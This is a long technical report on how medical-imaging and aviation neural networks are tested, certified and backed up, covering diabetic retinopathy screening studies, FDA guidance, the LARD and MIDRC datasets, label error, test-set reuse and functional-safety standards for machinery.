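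These figures are not directly comparable with IDx-DR's. The veterans' hospitals refer patients with any retinopathy, and 72 per cent of the cases in the data were mild, which IDx-DR is not meant to report. The companies knew this and could adjust their software. Image quality also differed between cities. Graders could not judge the images from 16 per cent of visits in Seattle, compared with 2.5 per cent in Atlanta, where staff routinely dilated patients' pupils.

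Experts regraded 735 of the visits to provide a better standard. On these, the hospitals' own graders had a sensitivity of 82 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent. All but one of the algorithms were significantly worse than the graders on at least one measure. Two found 93 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms. The most worrying result was that one algorithm detected only 74 per cent of proliferative cases, while the human graders missed none. The published 95 per cent intervals for the regraded visits are too narrow, because they extend only one standard error to each side and that error is calculated as if all 735 visits counted towards sensitivity. The correct intervals would be at least twice as wide.

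In a larger comparison from London, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits. They defined disease differently, counting a case as referable if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, or any disease of the macula.

| System | Referable cases found | Specificity | Proliferative cases found |
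|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 99.4% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 97.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 97.7% |

England's screening programme requires its human graders to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. Of the eight systems, only Remidio meets both requirements, and none would meet the goals set for IDx-DR. Yet Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that systems matching human graders on serious disease can safely decide which images a person needs to examine. Most of the differences in sensitivity came from mild retinopathy with disease of the macula, which human graders also often disagree about.

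For that use, a false alarm takes up a grader's time, whereas a false alarm from an autonomous system sends a patient to a specialist. A fixed sensitivity target of 85 per cent would exclude MONA and admit NEC, although NEC would leave 74 per cent of the visits for human graders and MONA would leave 23 per cent. Six of the companies also offered a second setting, aimed at more severe disease, with fewer false alarms and lower sensitivity. The target and the operating setting therefore have to be chosen together, for a stated use.

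Average results also don't show differences between groups of patients. MONA detected 88.5 per cent of referable cases among people aged 30 to 44, but 76.2 per cent among those aged 75 or over, even when images that human graders could not judge were excluded. Human graders also found less disease in older people, probably because cataracts and small pupils make the images worse. DRISTi detected 91 per cent of cases in white patients and 84 per cent in black patients. For serious disease, the differences between ethnic groups were small in all eight systems.

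The maker of IDx-DR did not take part in either comparison, although both research teams invited it. Only five of the 23 companies invited for the American study and eight of the 25 invited for the English one took part, and those that expected poor results may have stayed away. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review, describes a Dutch study of IDx-DR in which three specialists graded the images by two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity was 91 per cent under one set, which would have met the FDA's 85 per cent goal, and 68 per cent under the other, which would not. Its specificity barely changed. A target for such a system therefore has to specify the reference standard as precisely as the percentage.

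Other results look better. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 94 per cent and specificity of 89 per cent across 34 real-world studies. These figures include only images good enough to grade, and results varied with the camera and the country's income. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR and another system with ophthalmologists in Germany. It found that the main difficulties were missing or poor images and inadequate adaptation to local needs.

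A network's performance can also change after it has been successfully introduced. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* re-examined Google's system after it had screened about 600,000 patients. Even with the same software, its accuracy could have changed because of a new way of taking photographs, a change in camera calibration or a different mix of patients.

### Good practice and changes agreed in advance

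The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025. In short, developers should:

1. understand the intended use and involve experts from several disciplines throughout;
2. follow good practice in software engineering, device design and security;
3. evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients;
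4. keep training and test data independent;
5. choose a reference standard that suits the purpose;
6. fit the model to the available data and the intended use;
7. assess how people and the AI perform together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear and essential information;
10. monitor the device in use and manage the risks of retraining.

The IDx-DR trial followed several of these principles before they were written down, notably by using novice operators in ordinary clinics. The principles are voluntary and set no performance thresholds. A developer could follow all ten and still produce a system that detects only 70 per cent of cases, so they help an assessor judge whether a reported figure is trustworthy, but not whether it is high enough.

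Retraining is difficult to regulate because each new version is, strictly, a different device from the one tested. The special controls for IDx-DR required a protocol defining which changes were large enough to need a new application. A predetermined change control plan goes further, because the FDA approves certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The plan describes each intended change, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer that wants to support a second camera could plan to test the retrained network on 300 new patients with the disease and set a minimum acceptable sensitivity. If the network passes, the manufacturer may release it without a new application. Otherwise, the old version stays in use.

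The FDA published its final guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued a further version in August 2025. The guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains which changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The plans make the threshold more important because, after approval, the manufacturer runs the test and decides whether the new version of the device has passed.

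### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes it as a 67-page document covering a product's whole life. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report performance separately for relevant groups, such as those defined by age, sex, race, disease severity or equipment. It also recommends that they keep the test data independent of the development data, for instance by collecting them at different hospitals, and explain how they established the reference standard.

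On robustness, the draft focuses on whether results stay the same when the operator, device or occasion changes, as in the study that photographed 24 people ten times. It treats deliberate attacks, such as altered inputs or corrupted training data, as a cybersecurity issue. It sets no maximum loss of accuracy under a defined perturbation and leaves performance goals to each device's manufacturer and reviewers.

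The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. The FDA had placed the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October. Unlike the special controls, the guidance will not bind manufacturers even when it is final.

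### What manufacturers publish about their tests

Critics object that outsiders can seldom check whether manufacturers follow such recommendations. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined the public summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6 per cent of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6 per cent did not give their ages. Fewer than half provided detailed performance results. A hospital with many elderly patients could not tell from most summaries whether a device had the weakness that MONA showed in London.

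The amount of information published about even one product can vary widely, as with IDx-DR. Its 2018 summary includes patient numbers, confidence intervals, demographic data and the number of rejected images. For a later version, Innolitics found no details in the public document about the training data or who determined the correct answers for them. Journal publication can also be slow. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) described three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in August 2026, almost four years after the FDA first cleared the product.

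The FDA replies that its reviewers see far more than the public does. It states on its list of AI-enabled devices that it has reviewed each device's safety and effectiveness, including whether the study suited the intended use. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that all AI algorithms must be trained on data reflecting the intended patients and should be validated in that population. In the 2025 draft, the FDA also encourages manufacturers to publish a "model card", a short standard description of a model, its data and its performance.

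Information missing from a summary does not prove that a test was not done. But a clinic cannot use a confidential review to decide whether its own patients, cameras and staff resemble those in the trial, and the studies from Seattle, Atlanta and London show how much that resemblance matters. Manufacturers have a legitimate interest in protecting their software and training methods, but publishing the number of patients over 75 in a test and how many of them the device misclassified seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

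## Shared reference datasets: runway images, medical scans and repeated use

A reference dataset is a curated, documented collection that different developers and assessors use as a common standard. Clinics would depend less on manufacturers' summaries if competing products had to run on the same images. Two existing collections differ in who may see the test images. Anyone can download LARD, a set of runway images for research on automatic landing. MIDRC, a US collection of medical scans, publishes most of its images but withholds about a fifth for testing.

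### LARD: open images of runways

Daedalean did not publish the networks or training images of its landing system. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open alternative. The team, from Airbus and three other French organisations, made most of the images with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery. A program chooses positions for the aircraft and calculates where the runway's four corners appear in each image. Once someone enters a runway's coordinates, the program can label any number of images of it.

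| Part of LARD | Images | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, synthetic | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, synthetic | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

Only 103 of the images, or 0.6 per cent, are real. They come from landing videos on the web, and people marked the runway corners by hand. Even if a network found the runway in all 103, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 3 per cent, or about 8 per cent if the 38 runways, rather than the images, are treated as the independent samples.

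The ODD covers approaches in clear daylight to a fully visible runway with painted stripes at its threshold. The aircraft must be on course for only one runway. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) removed the single-runway restriction, because airports with two or more runways handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. They started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough satellite images. The new version has about 110,000 images from five sources: Google Earth Studio, two other satellite services and two flight simulators.

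LARD 2.0 still has only good-weather images, partly because the satellite services cannot simulate clouds or rain. It also excludes small airfields and any airport with poor satellite coverage. Daedalean's prototype had to work in visibility down to 4 km, so LARD could not cover even that system's full ODD.

### MIDRC: medical scans with a sequestered part

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) began in August 2020 to support AI research on COVID-19. Three American societies of radiologists and medical physicists lead it with federal funding. In *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, Kinahan counted 567,397 imaging studies in February 2025, of which MIDRC had released 189,997. Slides from MIDRC (2023) list more than 29,000 studies, apparently in the sequestered part.

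*Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program divides each new batch of scans between an open part and a sequestered part of the collection. The program first puts new scans from patients already in the collection in the same part as their earlier scans. It then groups the other patients by hospital, type of scan, COVID status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigns about 80 per cent of each group to the open part and 20 per cent to the sequestered part.

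In 2,000 trial runs on 5,000 patients, this method balanced the two parts better than simple random assignment, except for very rare groups. For example, the data included only 15 Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients, about three of whom would go to the sequestered part. If a network made no mistakes on those three, the upper bound on its error rate would still be 63 per cent.

A developer who wants to use the sequestered scans sends MIDRC a request with a finished algorithm and a description of the specific clinical task and intended patients. MIDRC draws a suitable sample of the scans and runs the algorithm on it in an isolated computing environment. It reports overall performance to the developer and the FDA, but not results for individual cases.

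FDA staff helped write the paper on the allocation method, and MIDRC reserves part of each batch for use in FDA applications, but the FDA still decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Baughan and colleagues expected the reserved data to speed up clinical use only "if accepted by regulating bodies".

### Coverage: how quickly the combinations multiply

Curators of a reference dataset start with the ODD. They list the conditions that could affect the network, divide each into categories and decide how many cases they need for every combination.

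Suppose that a landing system has to work in six kinds of weather and six kinds of light, including night and low sun from several directions. Suppose also that it must work at the 980 or so runways considered for LARD 2.0, in that dataset's three ranges of distance. The number of combinations is

6 × 6 × 980 × 3 = 105,840

LARD 2.0 has about as many images as there are combinations, but all of them show good weather. If its daylight counts as one kind of light, the images cover at most 2,940 combinations, or 3 per cent. Supporting a miss rate below 1 in 100 in every combination would take 300 independent images for each, or about 32 million in total. Adding three states of the runway surface and three of the lens would raise the total to 286 million.

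Combinations of variables can also outnumber the patients in a dataset. Baughan and colleagues' six variables, without the hospital, produce 9,072 combinations for 5,000 patients, so at least 4,072 combinations must have no patients.

Curators can reduce the number by grouping similar cases. Sorting the runways into 12 types would give 1,296 combinations and require about 390,000 images. This assumes that runways of the same type are equally difficult, but an unlisted feature can matter, such as the parallel runway that caused problems for Daedalean's system at Vero Beach. Curators can also cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination, as SMIRK's developers did for their driving scenarios. That could take as few as 5,880 images here, but it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun on a wet runway with worn markings.

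### Sampling and labelling

The curators then choose cases within each combination. Positions in the first LARD were mostly near the middle of the approach path, while those in LARD 2.0 are spread evenly over the permitted range. An even spread includes more of the difficult positions, which helps reveal failures, but evaluators must reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in service.

Written labelling rules have to settle doubtful cases, and can determine which network scores higher. At a large airport, an aircraft may be slightly outside the permitted path for a runway that its camera can see. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways inside the ODD and another to find these borderline runways too. They scored both by mean average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the detected boxes match the labels.

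| Runways that count as correct | Detector trained inside the ODD | Detector trained on borderline runways too |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD only | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Inside the ODD and borderline | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Bougacha and colleagues therefore propose an extended score that counts whichever set of borderline runways gives the detector its best result. This is reasonable for comparing research models but too generous for certification, because the detector's own output would help determine what counts as correct.

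### Measuring label error

Experts can disagree even under clear rules. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to grade the severity of lung disease on chest X-rays. The 22 radiologists who set the correct answers first had to pass a trial on ten cases. Three of them then graded each of the 814 test images. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect), was between 0.68 and 0.74. The organisers used the median grades as the reference, and the best algorithm's agreement with that reference was 0.885. This does not show that the algorithm was better than the radiologists, because a median of three grades contains less random error than any one of them.

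In a yes-or-no task, let e be the share of wrong labels and p the network's true error rate. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured error rate is

p(1 − e) + e(1 − p)

If 2 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a network that errs once in 1,000 cases has a measured error rate of 2.1 per cent, and a network that errs once in 10,000 has a measured rate of 2.0 per cent. The test can hardly distinguish the two networks, although the tenfold difference in their true error rates could decide whether a safety function meets its target.

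Curators can estimate e by having experts relabel a random sample. Rechecking only the cases where the network and the label disagree would miss cases where both are wrong in the same way.

Automatic labels can also be wrong, because runway coordinates in public databases are typically off by a few metres. At LARD 2.0's image size and a 60-degree field of view, a 3-metre sideways error in a corner's position shifts its label by less than half a pixel from 6 km away, but by about nine pixels from 280 metres. Bougacha and colleagues corrected the coordinates separately for each image source, using a network they had trained on 500 hand-labelled images. That network belongs to the same family as the detectors they tested, so an assessor should check a sample of its labels by hand.

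### Independence, versions and retirement

LARD 2.0 assigns whole airports to either training or testing, to keep near-copies of training images out of the test set. MIDRC assigns whole patients to one of its two parts, but it balances the parts by hospital, so both contain scans from the same hospitals. A good result on the sequestered part therefore does not show that a network will work at a hospital outside the collection. *Touchstone Benchmark* (2024) cites a study in which algorithms trained on scans from a hospital in Baltimore were less accurate at finding pancreatic tumours in scans from Heidelberg.

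The documentation should record where each image came from, who labelled it, what the curators rejected and which version of the dataset a result refers to. LARD 2.0 changed the task by narrowing the permitted sideways angle from 4 degrees to 3 and widening the range of descent angles, so a LARD score is hard to interpret without a version number. The first LARD paper gives the size of its test set as 2,315 images, although the parts add up to 2,324.

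Curators should also decide beforehand when to retire a test set, for instance after a set number of submissions or when hospitals replace their scanners. MIDRC withholds a competition's test cases until the competition ends and can then release them for training.

### What ISO/IEC 5259 leaves to the user

The ISO/IEC 5259 series gives curators a common vocabulary for this work. Its parts cover terminology, measures, management, process and governance. The second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), defines measurable characteristics of data. Some, such as accuracy, completeness and consistency, come from an older standard, ISO/IEC 25012. Others, such as balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness, matter particularly for machine learning.

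A curator could use these characteristics to describe LARD. Its labels are complete and its airports are diverse. Representativeness depends on the population the data should represent, so it has no single value.

The user has to name that population, choose which measures matter and set the values they must reach. ISO/IEC describes the document as suitable for any organisation that wants to achieve "their data quality objectives", so each organisation sets its own. A supplier could measure its labels properly and still report that 5 per cent are wrong. As with ISO/IEC 24029, a regulator or buyer who wants a minimum has to specify it separately. Article 10 of the EU AI Act imposes legal duties concerning data but sets no numerical minimums, and a measurement standard cannot supply them.

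### What happened to ImageNet's test set

The best evidence on how repeated use affects test sets comes from ordinary photographs. For years, researchers compared their networks on the same 50,000 ImageNet images, which are sorted into 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely following the original procedure. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

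The results did not support repeated use as the explanation for the lower accuracy on the new images. If developers had tuned their networks to the old images, the latest networks should have done little better than earlier ones on the new images. Instead, improvements on the old images carried over in full to the new ones, and the ranking of the networks barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

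In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then traced most of the drop to a statistical cause. Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones by how often people confirmed each label. Because only a few people had judged each image, random error in these rates biased the match. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they examined unexplained. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and also found little sign of overfitting to reused test data.

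These findings are more reassuring about rankings than about thresholds, because a careful attempt to reproduce a test set shifted every score by more than ten points. The same network could have passed a 75 per cent limit on the old images and failed it on the new ones.

Label errors were a separate problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten common test sets and asked people to check them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, with about 6 per cent wrong in ImageNet and 10 per cent in a collection of sketches. The true figures may be higher, because people checked only the flagged labels.

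Northcutt and colleagues published corrections, and other researchers relabelled ImageNet more thoroughly. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining mistakes of several leading networks and found that nearly half were not mistakes, so by then the labels had become a major limit on what the test could measure.

### How feedback wears out a safety test

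The ImageNet results do not prove that reuse is harmless in a safety test, which may have far fewer cases and a strict pass mark. If a network must make no errors in 300 cases to pass, one that errs on average once in 100 cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer submits ten such networks whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent.

Feedback makes this worse because developers can use each result to design the next network. The formula from the landing study, ε = √(ln(N/δ) / 2n), gives a worst case if N counts every network that any sequence of results could have led to. For ten submissions that each return a pass or fail, N is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. If each submission instead returns an exact score on 1,000 cases, there are 1,001 possible results each time, and N grows to about 10²⁷.

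| Use of 1,000 test cases | N | Largest gap between measured and true error rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tested once | 1 | 3.9 points |
| Ten networks, all chosen beforehand | 10 | 5.1 points |
| Ten in succession, told only pass or fail | 1,023 | 7.0 points |
| Ten in succession, told the exact score | 10²⁷ | 18 points |

The Kaggle results suggest that developers will rarely come close to the worst case. A regulator can avoid most of the risk simply by limiting the number of submissions and the detail of the feedback. In the MIDRC competition, each participant could submit up to three algorithms for the final test and learned the results only after it closed. The problem also arises when a company retests an updated product on old data, as the maker of IDx-DR did. *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* describes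 the FDA's research programme on evaluating such updates.

### Open or sequestered, fixed or renewed

Outsiders can find faults in an open test set. Northcutt and colleagues could check ImageNet's labels only because they had the images. An open set is also easy to share and suits research, where the main purpose is to compare methods. But a developer could train on LARD's test airports, deliberately or by accident, and an assessor could not easily detect it.

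A sequestered set prevents this, but users have to trust its custodian to find label errors and choose fair samples. Somebody must also pay for computers, staff and new data for as long as regulators rely on the set. The US National Institutes of Health funds MIDRC and was looking for contractors to support the programme in May 2026, according to its *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026).

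*MedPerf* (Karargyris, 2021) describes a platform for hospitals that cannot share their scans. The platform sends the algorithm to each hospital and evaluates it there. This makes it easier to test at many of them, although labelling practices may differ between hospitals.

For certification, the case for keeping the final test set private is much stronger than the case for publishing it. The custodian could publish the labelling rules, the number of cases in each group and a sample of images, and let an independent panel audit the rest.

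Even a sequestered set becomes outdated as cameras, aircraft and patients change. The National Academies propose that a committee of experts regularly update, randomise and modify the test scenarios to include recently discovered failures and stop developers from designing systems to pass particular cases. An independent, publicly funded body would publish the results, much as other bodies publish car crash test results. Companies would have to report accidents and near misses to this body.

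The proposal addresses a real weakness of fixed tests, but, as the ImageNet results show, new scenarios may be harder, and a network may then fail where an equally good one passed the year before. The committee could measure the change by running previously approved networks on both the old and new versions, and then adjust the threshold or explain why it should stay the same. Keeping part of the test fixed would also help.

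Scenarios based on recent failures would also distort the average, so the committee should report them separately from a random sample of ordinary use.

### Whether synthetic images can fill the gaps

Synthetic images are attractive because the combinations of conditions missing from a dataset are often rare, dangerous or expensive to photograph. But Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google's undisclosed processing of satellite images may introduce biases.

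LARD 2.0 allows a partial test of how well a network trained on synthetic images performs on images from other sources. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven versions of a detector on different mixtures of the five sources. The version trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had learned that program's runway models and textures. The version trained on all five sources had the best overall result. Versions trained on four came close to it, even on the source left out of their training.

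This supports using several simulators for training, but it does not show that the detector would work on real photographs, because all five test sources are synthetic and may share simplifications, such as clean lenses and good weather. To address this, the National Academies propose building detailed digital copies of a system and its surroundings, then using physical test sites to check that the copies behave like the originals. For example, a simulated radar should produce the same false objects from reflections as the real one.

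Developers could make a similar check for cameras by photographing some conditions and simulating the same scenes. Suppose a network misses 2 per cent of runways in simulated haze and 6 per cent in real haze. A miss rate of 3 per cent in simulated fog would then be poor evidence that the network meets a 5 per cent limit in real fog. If the simulated and real rates agreed closely in haze, rain and low sun, the result for fog would be more credible, though still an extrapolation.

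Synthetic images can therefore fill gaps in training data and help testers find failures, which engineers can then try to reproduce with a real camera. They cannot yet replace real test images as evidence of a failure rate. LARD's 103 real photographs are too few to establish how closely results on its synthetic images predict performance on a real approach, and the dataset does not yet include simulated fog to compare with real fog.

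## Machinery and nuclear plant: limits on how much a network may be relied on

Better test data support stronger claims about a network, but they do not make it practical to demonstrate a miss rate of one in ten million. Designers of machinery and nuclear plant can avoid having to do so by relying on conventional equipment for most or all of the protection. In a factory, this could be a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts one of them. The network then needs only modest accuracy. The DAL C ceiling in aviation also limits reliance on networks, but does so by excluding them from the most critical functions.

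### AI in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 hardly mentions AI. Its part on software lists design techniques with a recommendation for each SIL, and one entry is AI for fault correction, meaning software that works out how to respond to a fault. *AI at work* (2021) reports that the standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards. The entry does not settle whether a designer may use a network to detect people, because such a network does not correct faults.

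*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the AI a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, as engineers do for a relay. This fits the logic of the standard, but the designer then has to show that the network stays within its share. If the share is small, showing this again takes millions of independent test cases. Limiting reliance on the network is one way to make the share larger.

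### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes how AI could fit into safety systems of the kind IEC 61508 covers. It treats an architecture that can tolerate a failure as preferable to improving only the AI's quality. India adopted the same text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

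TR 5469 classifies AI on two scales. One of them, the technology class, depends on whether engineers have methods for showing that a component is safe. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component entirely under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that run the robot camera's network could be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

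The usage level describes the AI's role. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automatic decisions possible | The network cuts the robot's power |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | The network reports signs of wear in the light curtain |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that cuts the power |
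| B2 | Only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests tests to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The network warns people before they reach the curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | The network counts finished parts on a separate computer |

At level D, designers may use AI of any class under the existing standards, and it may continue learning in service. At all other levels, learning must end before the system enters service, and the requirements depend on the class. Class I needs only the existing standards. Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which designers must assemble from those standards and the methods that TR 5469 surveys. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no suitable set when they published the document. A Class II network that stops the robot by itself is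 therefore acceptable in principle, but TR 5469 does not link this to a SIL or an accuracy figure.

Designers have a strong incentive to claim level D. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim it for a system that helps operators refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. If gas leaks, the AI estimates the leakage rate and forecasts how the cloud will spread. A separate emergency shutdown, controlled by conventional logic, stops the refuelling when the hydrogen concentration reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4 per cent in air. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested the AI on experiments in an open-ended channel because they knew of no open dataset for a ship's tank space. The mismatch between channel and tank space would be a serious weakness in a safety function, but it is tolerable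 here if the shutdown really is independent.

The claim of level D is doubtful, however. The forecast is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same hydrogen readings, so a sensor that reads too low will make the forecast understate the danger and will also delay the shutdown.

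### TS 22440 and the dispute over the scheme

A technical specification, TS 22440, is due to follow in three parts, with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. ISO/IEC first planned a single document, then registered Part 1, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, as a separate project in May 2024. Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Developers are to use it alongside existing standards such as IEC 61508.

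AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, a consultation by the British standards body BSI. The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development and found no existing standard on the subject.

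Standards committees do not normally publish comments on their drafts, so outsiders can't easily follow disputes over individual requirements. But critics have objected publicly to the scheme in TR 5469, which ISO and IEC planned to use as a basis for later documents. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, by two experts from the German accident insurers' safety institute, examined a draft of TR 5469 and found that its usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole system is. A gripper that can bruise a finger and a press that can crush a person could both be at level A1.

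KAN also objected that the technology class depends on whether functional safety standards can handle a technology, although TR 5469 was written because such standards were lacking. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a network and still place it in different classes. KAN preferred to start from characteristics such as how fully the system can be described. The published TR 5469 describes such factors as highly relevant to the classification but gives no rule for applying them. KAN's first objection is easier to answer, because a designer who follows IEC 61508 has to determine a SIL from the hazard anyway. This second objection is more serious, because the difference between Class II and Class III decides whether a network may be used in a safety function at all.

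### A camera backed by a light curtain

Suppose the factory installs a light curtain along the painted line and connects both it and the camera to the robot's power relay, so that either can stop the arm. A person is in danger only if both fail. The probability of this is

P(both fail) = P(curtain fails) × P(network misses the person, given that the curtain has failed)

The numbers in this example are invented, and the curtain is deliberately much less reliable than a good certified product so that both devices affect the result. The curtain fails to react to one entry in 20,000, and the network misses one person in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both devices fail in one entry in 20 million, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸. At ten entries an hour, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which is within SIL 2.

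This greatly reduces the testing the network needs. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent entries without a miss support a rate of one in 1,000, and the factory could observe them in under two weeks. If the network on its own had to achieve one in 20 million, the factory would need 60 million entries, which would take almost 700 years.

Now suppose that one curtain failure in 100 has a cause that also stops the network from protecting the person. The second factor in the formula is no longer 0.001, but

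0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

Both devices then fail in 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ of entries, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, and the system drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Replacing the network with a perfect one would hardly help, because the shared cause alone contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. Once the network is reasonably good, removing shared causes improves safety more than further training does. Engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor, and a scoring method in IEC 61508 gives sensors values from 1 to 10 per cent.

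The relay is an obvious shared cause of failure. If its contacts weld together, neither device can cut the power. If the brakes are worn, the arm may travel too far even when both devices detect the person in time. The same signal may also switch off both devices while a pallet passes through, or both may fail to cover a gap behind the machine that nobody considered in the risk analysis. Separate relays and power supplies remove some of these causes, but a mistake in the risk analysis can make all the devices ineffective, however many are installed.

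A second network is a weaker backup than a light curtain because two networks tend to find the same people difficult. Suppose that one entry in 100 involves a kneeling technician, and that each network misses a tenth of these technicians and nobody else. Each then misses one person in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But even if the networks err independently on kneeling technicians, both miss

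1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

of the people who enter, which is 100 times as many. If they miss exactly the same technicians, the second network adds nothing.

TR 5469 recommends reducing such overlap by using different teams, labelling rules, training data, computers and sensors. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, expresses doubt that small differences are enough. Training on the same images in a different order has unpredictable effects and cannot correct a missing requirement. A different kind of sensor, such as a light beam, is more promising because it does not depend on what a person looks like.

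A permanent speed limit works whether or not the network detects a person. Reducing the arm's speed from 2 metres per second to 0.25 cuts its kinetic energy to 1/64, though a slow arm can still trap someone against a wall. If the designer saves time by slowing the arm only when the network detects a person, the speed limit depends on the network and is no longer an independent backup.

### What a monitor can detect

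Designers can also add monitors that check the network while it runs and trigger a safe action if something looks wrong. Adelard groups monitors by whether they check the network's inputs and surroundings, its internal state or its outputs. For the robot camera, a light meter could stop the arm when the factory becomes too dark, and a conventional program could stop the arm if it leaves a permitted space.

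Checks on the surroundings work best when the condition is easy to measure, such as light level. A light meter cannot recognise clothing that was missing from the training images. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to do this, but Adelard advises against relying on them heavily, because they depend on training data and share many of the network's assurance problems. SMIRK's detector, for example, caused most of the system's failures to detect road workers. Adelard also warns against treating a network's confidence value as a probability in a reliability calculation.

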